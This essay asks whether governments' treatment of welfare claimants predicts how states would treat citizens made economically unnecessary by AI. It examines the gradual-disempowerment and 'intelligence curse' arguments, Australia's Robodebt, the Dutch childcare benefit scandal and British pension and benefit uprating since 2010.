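# Welfare claimants as a precedent for citizens whom an automated state does not need

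## The claim that states care for people because they need them

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that governments look after their populations largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and that machines able to do the same work would remove that reason. Welfare claimants are people of working age who live wholly or partly on public benefits for low income, unemployment or disability, and they already provide relatively little labour, tax or military service. Most rich countries pay such benefits and attach conditions to them, such as proof of income or evidence that the claimant is looking for work. If the argument is right, the way governments treat claimants now shows how they would treat nearly everyone else once machines could do this work.

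The argument is about leverage, meaning the ability to make a government worse off if it ignores you. Train drivers have labour leverage because they can stop the trains, withholding work that others need. People have tax leverage if they pay the taxes that fund a state, or could avoid paying them. Saying that a state "needs" someone is shorthand, since ministers, officials and commanders make the decisions and the argument concerns what they stand to lose.

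### What governments get from their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this claim. The title refers to a loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that happens piece by piece as AI replaces people, without any sudden takeover. People have explicit influence over large institutions when they vote and choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because no institution could run without their work and thinking, so its leaders have to keep enough of them fed, trained and willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more for states than elections do, and say it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

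States rely on their citizens for labour in the economy and administration, for tax revenue and for military service. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, treat this reliance as a main cause of more inclusive government. A country that competes through skilled work has to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army from the general population has a reason to extend political rights. They apply the same reasoning to autocracies, arguing that in South Korea and Taiwan the need to invest in education and the rule of law helped produce democracy two generations later.

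People also contribute their obedience. No government could collect taxes or keep order if it had to use force on everyone all the time. Its officials are people too, and a caseworker applies a rule with some judgment, while a soldier may refuse to fire. Even a totalitarian ruler has to staff a police force and consider the possibility of a coup. In *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, Borretti describes this as a power to "veto the political order" by withdrawing one's contribution, as when lorry drivers strike or the police stand back and let a protest bring down a government.

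Rentier states already depend less on their citizens because their income comes mainly from sources such as oil rather than from taxing the population. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that rulers with oil money can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. However, some Gulf monarchies support citizens whose work they hardly need, so the comparison should be made with care.

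### How AI would weaken the dependence

The paper's account of the change starts with taxes. If AI systems did most of the work, they would also generate most of the income that a government can tax. A finance ministry would then gain less from schools and healthy workers, and more from whatever helps AI businesses.

The army and police restrain a government in two ways today. A government cannot badly mistreat the people its soldiers and officers come from, because those soldiers and officers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individuals and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance weaken both restraints. They also weaken protest as a last resort for everyone else, because a government that can predict unrest and stop it early has less to fear from it.

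The paper describes a similar risk in the law. AI systems already draft contracts and analyse legal documents, and they might one day draft statutes, interpret them and decide cases, which would reduce human discretion. The law could also become so complex that people could not use it without a machine's help, and most of what citizens can demand from the state is set out in law.

Governments might automate their work even if nobody in them wished citizens harm, because a rival state may automate first and software costs less than a civil service over the long run. An AI system that stays under control also takes no bribes and builds no power base of its own. But it does not refuse orders on grounds of conscience either, so replacing corrupt officials with such systems also removes officials who would disobey.

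The milder outcome in the paper, relative disempowerment, could look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters or cutting back civil liberties. In the severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to keep even basic freedom.

One obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would solve an economic problem but create a political one. They argue that governments that depended on their citizens' taxes have historically had to give those citizens a say. People who live on state payments lose that influence, and the state gains economic leverage over them. Nearly everyone would then be in a position similar to that of a welfare claimant.

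David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". He said that people without jobs would have time for politics, and that activism would be their only means of influence. Governments can tolerate roadblocks and civil disobedience at present because most people have to go to work. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had free days, Duvenaud expects that the state would either collapse or clamp down. It would also have one less reason for restraint, because it would no longer need workers to move about freely. On this account, people lose their freedom because they have become too troublesome rather than too weak to matter.

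### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a harsher forecast in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that "powerful actors", meaning states, corporations and large bureaucracies, care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, through votes or a credible threat to the regime. A government builds schools because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. Silicon Valley firms give their engineers free meals and laundry because the engineers could leave for a competitor.

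The title adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with mixed economies. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces labour to have a similar but stronger effect, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs human soldiers and officials. They would see the curse taking hold if AI companies supplied a share of government revenue similar to oil's share in Norway (about 30 percent) or Saudi Arabia (75 percent). In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Governments under the curse would have an incentive to "decimate public funding", including support for the unemployed, and a country that taxed AI companies to pay a basic income might fall behind its rivals.

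If votes move governments independently of taxes, as the second of the two reasons implies, then people who pay no tax but still vote keep some influence over the state, which is a problem for this forecast. Drago and Laine partly concede this in *The Intelligence Curse*, where they credit Norway's escape to the strong democracy it had built before it found oil. They are pessimistic because they think few countries resemble Norway.

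How much people fear losing their leverage depends on what they think sustains public generosity. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, distinguishes three positions. On the "thin veneer" view, welfare systems mask a balance of threats and would disappear if the threats did. Believers in a "deep utopia" hold that people want to share and will share more as they grow richer. They can point to centuries of rising redistribution, which continued even as armies became smaller and more technical and popular revolt presumably became less frightening. Leicht prefers the "thick veneer" view, on which laws and habits would sustain support for some time after people lost their leverage but would then decay, and those who suffered would have no means of restoring them.

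### How much one government still needs its workers

The United States is far from the world these writers describe, because its federal government relies mainly on taxing labour and is nothing like a rentier state. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger et al., 2026), a brief from the research organisation RAND, estimates that taxes on labour generate about two-thirds of federal revenue. Brookings, a think tank, puts the share at about three quarters, using data for 2023. A longer RAND study, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), attributes 84 percent of revenue in 2024 to individual and payroll taxes, though individual income tax also falls on investments.

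The expected loss of work is also far smaller than the argument requires. Wenger cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. The losses would fall hardest on well-paid people such as lawyers, analysts and software developers. That would hurt the budget out of proportion to the number of jobs lost, because high earners receive so much of the taxable income, but most of the workforce would still have work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026) doubts that the tax base will shrink much, since workers displaced by earlier waves of technological change found new occupations. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people across almost all mental work at once.

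Price and Suresh also modelled the extreme case, in which AI displaces all human labour. They found that higher company profits would not make up for the lost income tax unless corporate tax rates roughly doubled. If competition pushed the price of AI down to what it costs to run, there would be little profit to tax, and falling prices could cut revenue further. A government in that position would be short of money, so it would have a strong reason to protect human jobs while they still existed. The RAND brief includes tax reforms meant to raise the demand for labour. The independence from citizens that Kulveit, Drago and their co-authors fear therefore also requires governments to learn to collect from AI what they now collect from wages.

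### The poor as a forecast

The idea that poor people experience first what others will experience later is older than this debate. Virginia Eubanks, a professor at the State University of New York, set it out in *Want to Predict the Future of Surveillance?*, a 2014 article in the magazine *The American Prospect*. Edward Snowden's recent disclosure of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency had astonished many Americans, but not Eubanks. About ten years earlier, she had interviewed a young mother on welfare, whom she calls Dorothy, about the payment card on which American claimants receive their benefits. Dorothy thought the cards were great, except that her caseworker routinely tracked her by looking at the record of her purchases. She told Eubanks that poor women were the test subjects for surveillance technology, and that Eubanks should pay attention to what happened to them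 because she was next.

Eubanks was writing about surveillance, not about what a state needs from its people. Dorothy's warning that officials use a method first on claimants and later on others does not explain why claimants come first. Maréchal (2015), in *First They Came for the Poor*, quoted the warning and asked why so few Americans object to such monitoring. Welfare offices made claimants submit the same birth certificates and Social Security cards repeatedly. Single mothers who could not or would not name their child's father risked losing their aid. People who received public money through tax rebates were generally richer and received much larger sums, but they had to document very little. Maréchal attributes the lack of wider objection largely to Americans' faith in work, their suspicion that poor people will do almost anything to avoid it, and a particular hostility to black single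 mothers. Many claimants themselves supported the checks.

Joined to the argument about AI, the warning grows into a prediction about how governments will treat people in general. It has four premises.

1. Claimants have little labour leverage and little tax leverage.
2. Governments treat claimants badly.
3. Governments treat claimants badly because claimants have so little of this leverage.
4. AI will put most citizens in the position that claimants occupy now.

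If all four are true, most citizens can expect bad treatment.

The first premise is only partly true, since some claimants have jobs and most pay tax on things they buy. But few could noticeably affect a government by withdrawing their work or money. The second depends on the country, the period, and what counts as bad treatment: the size of the payment, the conditions attached to it, the handling of mistakes, or the loss of political rights. By Maréchal's figures, a Californian family of three with no income could receive at most $638 to $714 a month in 2011, when the official minimum standard of adequate care was $1,135. The fourth is a forecast, and the RAND figures indicate roughly how much would have to change for it to come true.

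Most of the dispute concerns the third premise, because it makes a causal claim. Maréchal's evidence fits another cause just as well: deservingness, the public's judgment of whether a person in need ought to get help. If governments neglect claimants because they lose nothing by it, mass unemployment would spread the neglect. But if the cause is voters' suspicion that claimants are avoiding work, that suspicion might fade once everyone knew that machines had taken the jobs.

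### Other ways to make neglect costly

A government can lose more than labour and taxes by ignoring people, and someone with no job may still hold several kinds of leverage.

Voting is the most widespread form of political influence, and a citizen who pays no income tax has the same vote as one who does. Some people who accept much of the disempowerment argument therefore reject the link it draws between taxation and representation. Electorates already include many people who pay little direct tax, and paying it gives an ordinary person little influence. Others put more trust in democratic institutions generally. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that writers on disempowerment underrate how markets and democracy have sustained liberal societies despite earlier predictions of crisis. Bruenig (2026), in *AI could destroy the labor market*, expects ordinary social democratic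 policy to cope with AI's effects on incomes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections would continue while voters gradually lost control over decisions.

Disruption means stopping the ordinary working of offices, roads or cities. People without jobs can do this, but they need numbers, organisation and police who hesitate to clear the street. It is also dangerous, as Duvenaud's forecast shows, because a government may respond with force instead of concessions.

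A single person can use a right enforceable in court to make a government pay or stop an action, provided a statute or constitution grants the right, a lawyer takes the case and officials obey the judge. Allies are people or organisations that use their own leverage on claimants' behalf, such as trade unions, churches, political parties or businesses that sell to claimants.

Public sympathy helps claimants through other people's votes and consciences. Leicht traces much of this sympathy to shared risk. Workers can imagine losing their jobs, so unemployment benefits feel to them partly like insurance. Leicht doubts that a small class of owners with no prospect of needing help would feel the same way about a population that lived on transfers.

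Finally, property such as savings, shares or a legal claim on a national resource gives a person an income that does not depend on the government's annual budget. Writers disagree about how well it would protect owners who produce nothing. Duvenaud told Wiblin that they would be in "a very vulnerable position", while Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects the few who own capital or run governments and AI companies to keep their power as most others lose theirs.

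### What would count against the third premise

One can study the history of claimants, and of other people whom governments did not need, by asking which of these kinds of leverage each group held and what then happened to the group.

If a government treated a group well despite not needing its work or taxes, or badly despite needing its work, that would count against the third premise. If a group's treatment changed sharply, for better or worse, while the government's need for it stayed the same, that would suggest that something else caused the change.

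In the argument that states care for people because they need them, people are protected by their ability to refuse to work. Plantation owners in the American South needed enslaved workers and treated them with great cruelty, but the law and the whip kept those workers from withholding their labour. They had very little leverage despite being needed, so their treatment does not refute the argument.

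A group that a government treated well without needing it may still have had leverage, such as votes, lawyers or roadblocks. Its case would refute the third premise as it stands, but not the broader claim that governments neglect people who have no leverage of any kind. The forecast for an automated economy would then depend on whether AI also takes away these other kinds of leverage. The broader claim becomes impossible to refute if every kindness is attributed to sympathy and sympathy counts as leverage. A fair test requires establishing what a group could do to a government before looking at how the government treated it.

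If Leicht is right that habits of support outlast the leverage behind them, a few years of continued support prove little, because the decline may not have begun. A government that has spent two generations supporting people it does not need, through recessions and changes of leadership, is much stronger evidence against the third premise than one that has done so for a single parliament.

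## Automated debt recovery in Australia and the Netherlands

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to demand repayment of social security benefits, mostly from unemployed people and students. The Dutch childcare benefit scandal unfolded over roughly the same years, but its victims were parents who had jobs or were studying. In both countries, officials relied on software and rigid rules to find supposed overpayments, and demanded large sums from people who owed little or nothing. If governments treat claimants badly because they do not need the claimants' work or taxes, the Dutch parents should have fared noticeably better than the Australians.

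### Income averaging

Australians on unemployment benefit report their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits office, and the law ties each payment to that fortnight's earnings. Employers also report each worker's earnings to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. Officials were comparing the two records long before Robodebt. In about 20,000 cases a year where the gap looked serious, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

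A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, later described the change in an overview that the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023) reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. Centrelink now asked claimants to explain the gap themselves online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the result as their actual earnings. This method, called income averaging, is reliable only for people whose pay hardly changes.

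Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and then loses her job. For the second half she earns nothing, truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Assume for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. Her wages for the year are $26,000, an average of $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights.

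| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Wages she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Wages after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | no claim | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | $450 |

She owes nothing, but averaging gives her a debt of 13 times $450, or $5,850. Centrelink also added a 10 percent penalty to debts, which would bring hers to $6,435.

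Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit eventually stopped the practice, had a similar history. She had worked full time for six months and then claimed a student benefit for the other six, as Peter Whiteford recounts in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Whiteford analysed government data on these benefits for the Royal Commission. Among people with some income, he found that under 3 percent of those on youth payments and about 5 percent of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over the year. More than 80 percent of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over $200 a fortnight.

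Claimants had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. In the 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of people made contact, and many who had moved house never saw the letter. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online system.

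Private debt collectors pursued some of those who did not pay, and the government could take their tax refunds. A Senate committee heard that freedom of information requests were often the only way to learn how a debt had arisen. One person told the committee, "I just paid the full amount to get it over and done with" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2022).

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court's summary of the later class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each.

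### Four years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which makes benefits policy, warned that the law required the use of actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might not comply. A briefing in February 2015 told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison, who had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", approved further work on it. The proposal that went to cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and said that no change in the law was necessary. The cabinet expected the package to save $1.7 billion over five years.

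The scheme began full operation in September 2016, sending 20,000 notices a week. By January 2017 the press was running many stories about false debts, including one about a young man's suicide. Ministers responded by attacking the people who complained. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law, which gave ministers an answer to critics for the next two years. Officials had given the Ombudsman a false account of how they had handled the 2014 legal warning.

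Some claimants successfully challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Bill Shorten, the Labor minister who later oversaw the benefits agency, said that the tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging from 2016 onwards. In March 2017, according to *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five detailed rulings against averaging. The department could have appealed or stopped averaging, but it corrected the individual debt and kept using the same method on everyone else.

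The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other claimants and their lawyers could not easily learn of them. An appeal would have moved a case to a higher level, where rulings were public. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reported the Royal Commission's finding that avoiding appeals had shielded the department from bad publicity. At least one official worried, in an email described by the Goulburn Post, that leaving a "zero-debt" ruling unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box". In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the department a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but officials never had it finalised or acted on it.

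The government, by then led by Morrison, won the May 2019 election with Robodebt still running. Claimants could vote, and the scheme had been in the news for more than two years, but they were a few hundred thousand people spread across the country, and the government did not lose enough votes over the scheme to be defeated.

Two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. In the first case, brought by Madeleine Masterton, the government's own solicitors advised in March that averaging could not prove a debt. Officials then recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion about averaging. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged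 income alone. Soon afterwards it settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt.

### Refunds, settlements and findings against officials

The law firm Gordon Legal launched a class action on the day of the announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the claim that it had unjustly kept claimants' money. The government then promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. In November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, it agreed to pay a further $112 million, including legal costs. That was less than $300 each for roughly 394,000 people, on top of their refunds.

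Justice Bernard Murphy (2021), who approved the settlement, called the affair "a shameful chapter" and said that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful, and preferred to assume a blunder rather than a conspiracy. Such evidence emerged only after Labor won the 2022 election and set up the Royal Commission, whose July 2023 report showed how early officials had received legal warnings.

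Gordon Legal appealed against the original settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another $475 million. Announcing the deal in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland blamed the former government's "heartless and disastrous policies". The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose a fixed sum can expect it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. About 125,000 people registered, an average of about $3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost of Robodebt to the government above $2.4 billion, well over the savings the cabinet had expected from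 the whole package.

The people who ran the scheme have lost much less. The Australian Public Service Commission found that two former heads of the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had breached the public service code of conduct. It found that one of them, Kathryn Campbell, had breached it 12 times. According to SBS, an Australian broadcaster, the inquiry found breaches by ten other officials but did not name them.

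In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the 2015 cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corruption. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key statements they had made to its investigators would be inadmissible in a criminal court. Both had already retired (The Point, *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers*, 2026).

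### The Dutch childcare benefit

The Dutch childcare benefit pays part of the cost of nurseries and childminders for parents who work, study or are preparing for work. In a couple, both parents normally have to qualify. The tax office pays the benefit in advance, based on the family's estimated income, and checks the details afterwards. Parents on low incomes receive the largest share of their costs, so they have the most to repay if the office decides they were not entitled to the benefit.

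Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, or if a form or signature was missing, the office could reclaim the entire year's benefit. A family missing receipts for a few hundred euros might therefore owe many thousands, and several such years could bring the debt to tens of thousands. Officials could also refuse a normal repayment plan if they decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

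The Dutch tax office used a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff to check. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Investigators also treated all the parents who used a suspect childminding agency as possible fraudsters and stopped their payments as a group. The Dutch scheme was less automated than Robodebt, because people read the files and signed the decisions.

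Courts made matters worse for most of this period. The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for disputes over benefits, repeatedly ruled that the law did not allow the tax office to reduce a repayment in proportion to the error. Even a parent with a good lawyer could take a case to the highest court and lose. The court abandoned this reading in October 2019, within weeks of the Australian Solicitor-General's advice on averaging.

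By then other people had made the issue public. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, noticed that many parents from one childminding agency had the same trouble, and she pursued their cases for years. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of these families. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published internal documents. Two members of parliament, Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party and Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democrats, a party in the governing coalition, kept demanding answers from ministers. The junior minister responsible for the tax office resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee reported that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials.

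Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte stayed on as caretaker, led the party that won the most seats in the election two months later, and returned as prime minister in January 2022 with the same four coalition parties. Prosecutors had already decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax office.

Compensation has taken far longer than the resignation. About 69,500 parents, not all of them victims, had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in the government's official publications, Officiële Bekendmakingen. The agency in charge had assessed all of these applications by the end of 2025, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Every recognised victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. Assessors had at first rejected some parents whom they later recognised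 as victims, according to a minister's answers to the Senate in March 2026 (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

Many parents are still claiming for further losses, such as a house or a career. After members of parliament complained that some parents had been waiting since 2020, the government answered that it still aims to compensate every affected parent by the end of 2027 (Officiële Bekendmakingen). In its February progress report, the Ministerie van Financiën (2026) also describes separate schemes for the parents' children, former partners and bereaved relatives. Public concern has meanwhile shifted partly to overpayment, and in a ministerial letter of mid-2026 the government responded to reports in the newspaper *NRC* that some parents may have received too much (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2026).

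### What stopped the schemes

Australian claimants escaped the debts mainly through litigation, and American claimants had won larger victories in court half a century earlier. The law favoured the Australians from the start because it required debts to be calculated from actual fortnightly income. Getting officials to obey rulings and finding a lawyer who could afford to bring the class action were much harder.

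Officials ignored the tribunal for more than two years after Carney's first ruling, and gave way only when the Federal Court was about to examine the method in public. Murphy thought the class action would probably not have gone ahead unless Gordon Legal had worked on a no-win, no-fee basis and agreed to cover the claimants' costs if they lost. The firm could take that risk because the government owed money to hundreds of thousands of people under the same faulty method. It would have had much less incentive to do so for a claimant with an unusual grievance.

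Litigation is also a poor defence against a harsh law. When Dutch parents went to court, the tax office could point to a statute, and for years judges agreed with its reading. If the Australian parliament had passed a law in 2015 that allowed averaging, Amato would probably have lost too. The Royal Commission thought such a law would have met strong opposition in parliament and among the public. That may be why nobody proposed one, and it suggests that claimants had some protection because the government could not legalise their mistreatment without doing so openly.

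Dutch parents depended more on politics, especially on allies. Omtzigt and Leijten could question ministers in public, and the journalists had readers who were not in debt. Even so, about five years passed between the first mass stoppages of benefits in 2014 and the court's reversal, while full-scale Robodebt lasted a little over three years. The Dutch government then paid much more compensation per person, though its victims had usually faced much larger demands.

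Shorten (2021), then in opposition, complained that no Australian minister had suffered any penalty, whereas "the entire Government stepped down" in the Dutch case. But Dutch voters returned the same parties to power within a year or so, while the Australian coalition lost office in 2022, for many reasons besides Robodebt. Nobody went to prison in either country. Taxpayers covered the bill in both, so individual ministers and officials did not necessarily lose much when their governments lost billions. This weakens litigation as a deterrent, because the people who decide whether to break the law rarely pay the damages.

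Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends 57 measures. Several are ways to catch such a scheme earlier, including publishing important first-level tribunal rulings, considering legal aid's public role when setting its budget, and letting independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. Publishing rulings would probably have helped most, because any community lawyer could have read Carney's reasoning in March 2017 and used the same argument for the next client.

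### Did having a job protect anyone?

The Dutch case counts against the view that claimants suffer because the state does not need their work. The tax office pursued parents who worked, paid tax and received childcare benefit so that they could keep working. For years, the government damaged its own supply of labour and tax by driving these parents into debt.

The Australian victims also had closer ties to paid work than the word "claimant" suggests. Averaging could create a false debt only for people who had earned wages during the period. Many victims had claimed for a few months between jobs or while studying. By Whiteford's figures, about 500,000 people joined Newstart and 325,000 left it in the 2015 tax year. Robodebt fell hardest on people who had taken part-time or casual work, although Australian governments had changed benefits law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants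 to do so.

The groups in the Australian and Dutch cases both mostly had some work, and their governments wanted that work. The two cases therefore do not really compare people without jobs with people who had them, which makes it harder to blame the harm in either country on a lack of economic usefulness.

A defender of the leverage argument could reply that the Dutch parents, though needed, had no practical way to withhold their work. A nurse in Rotterdam who has lost her childcare benefit cannot stop the hospital by herself, and her colleagues are unlikely to strike over her tax file. So neither the Dutch parents nor the Australian claimants had any labour leverage, and the harm to both groups is consistent with the argument. I think this reply is right, but it also weakens the leverage argument, because most employees are in the nurse's position most of the time. If their jobs give them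 so little protection against the state, then losing those jobs to AI would remove less protection than the defender supposes.

Governments may look after the workforce as a whole because they need it, while doing great harm to small parts of it. The Dutch applicants made up less than 1% of the country's workers, and the economy could absorb the cost of their misfortune. Neither the Australian nor the Dutch case shows how a government would treat a large majority of its people, whether or not it needed their work. Both cases do show that a state's need for workers in general gives little protection to the particular workers its officials decide to pursue.

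### Other explanations

Prejudice can explain much of who suffered in the Netherlands, but not why the punishment was so severe. Nationality affected who came under suspicion, and families with a migrant background were heavily represented among the victims. However, the rule that turned a small error into a whole year's debt applied to anyone the tax office caught, including parents born in the Netherlands to Dutch parents. Prejudice also does not explain Australia's Robodebt, whose software looked for a gap between two income records and did not need to consider a person's origin.

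In both countries, low income made people more likely to receive the benefit, less able to pay an accountant or lawyer, and more likely to be ruined by a sudden bill. The Australian Senate committee heard that the debts fell disproportionately on vulnerable people. Between 2017 and 2020, both governments went from pursuing the victims to paying them compensation, after courts, reporters and politicians had made the policy hard to defend. Poverty does not explain this change, because the victims were no richer in 2020 than in 2017, and their governments had no greater need of their work.

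Suspicion of claimants helps to explain how the schemes began. When Morrison promised to police welfare, he claimed that Australians would not tolerate people who "rort", or cheat, the system. Dutch politicians had demanded a tougher line on benefit fraud after reports in 2013 that organised gangs were bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim allowances. In both countries, ministers could expect to gain support by recovering money and had little reason to ask how often the demands were wrong. The public judges claimants differently depending on the benefit, but the Dutch case suggests that having a job does not protect people from suspicion if they receive a payment that others are thought to abuse.

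Claimants' isolation from one another is the explanation that best fits the course of events. Each letter went to one household about its own earnings or receipts, so people assumed that they had made a mistake or that nobody else had the same problem. In Australia, the rulings for claimants who won were unpublished, so other claimants did not learn of them. The Dutch scheme began to fail once González Pérez and the reporters compared many families' cases. In Australia, two individual lawsuits ended income averaging because either could have produced a public ruling on a method used throughout the scheme. Gordon Legal then combined hundreds of thousands of claims in one action, and the government promised refunds once its own adviser expected it to lose.

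## Pensioners and working-age claimants in Britain since 2010

The victims in Australia and the Netherlands mostly had some work, which made it hard to compare people a government needs with people it does not. In Britain, most pensioners do no paid work, and neither do many working-age claimants. Yet since 2010 governments have raised the State Pension faster than wages while letting the basic unemployment benefit fall behind prices. If governments stopped looking after people simply because they did not work, pensioners should have done as badly as the unemployed.

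### How the triple lock works

Every April the government raises the State Pension by the growth in average earnings, the growth in prices or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. A coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats announced this rule, known as the triple lock, in 2010.

The state pension will rise by 3.9 percent in April 2027, in line with earnings growth, which was higher than price growth of 3.5 percent, according to the work and pensions secretary's *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates* (McFadden, 2026). The full pension for people who have retired since 2016 is £241.30 a week in the 2026–27 tax year, according to the financial advice site Unbiased, so it will increase by £9.41 a week, or about £490 a year. If it rose only with prices, as most working-age benefits do, it would increase by £8.45 a week.

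A difference of £1 a week is small, but the triple lock also works as a ratchet. If prices rise by 6 percent and earnings by 2 percent in one year, and the figures swap the next, prices and earnings each rise by 8.1 percent over the two years. The pension rises by 6 percent twice, or 12.4 percent in total, and the extra is permanent. In *What a ratchet!*, a paper from the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, Curtice and Clegg (2026) count eight years since the rule began in which either prices outpaced earnings or earnings grew by less than 2.5 percent.

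The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates in *What do you need to know about the triple lock?* (2026) that a full pension is now about £1,500 a year higher than it would be had it risen in line with earnings since 2010. The State Pension costs £154 billion a year, roughly as much as the defence and education ministries spend together, and the triple lock accounts for £16 billion of that.

Pensioners have no legal right to most of this advantage. According to the House of Commons Library, the law requires the pension to rise at least in line with earnings. Any larger increase is a political promise. Ministers suspended the triple lock in April 2022, after the end of pandemic wage subsidies distorted the earnings figures, and then restored it.

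### Fourteen years of cuts for other claimants

Until 2010, governments normally raised working-age benefits in line with prices. From 2013 they raised most of them by only 1 percent a year for three years, and from 2016 to 2020 they froze them. Brewer and Clegg (2024), in *Ratchets, retrenchment and reform*, compared the results with the State Pension.

| 2010 to 2024 | Basic State Pension | Basic unemployment benefit |
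|---|---|---|
| Change in value after inflation | +16.0% | −7.6% |
| Share of average earnings in 2010 | 23.4% | 15.7% |
| Share of average earnings in 2024 | 25.9% | 13.8% |

Average earnings rose by just 2 percent after inflation over the same period, so pensioners gained on workers as well as on the unemployed.

Two other rules cut payments to particular families. The benefit cap limits the total a working-age household can receive, whatever its rent or number of children. The two-child limit, which began in 2017, stopped parents from claiming extra support for a third or later child. It applied to Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age, which is paid only to those whose income and savings fall below certain limits.

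Brewer and Clegg measured the combined effect by applying the benefit rules of 2010 and those of 2024 to the same survey of households, keeping taxes and the economy fixed. On average, pensioner households were £800 a year better off under the 2024 rules. Working-age households on benefits lost £1,500, and those with nobody in work lost £2,200. Families on benefits with three or more children lost £4,600.

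Working-age claimants also had to do more to keep their payments. An unemployed person may have to spend 35 hours a week looking for work, and after four weeks must accept any job within a 90-minute commute. Conditions of some kind applied to 1.8 million people in late 2016 and to 3 million in August 2023, including 760,000 who already had jobs. People drawing a State Pension do not have to meet any such conditions.

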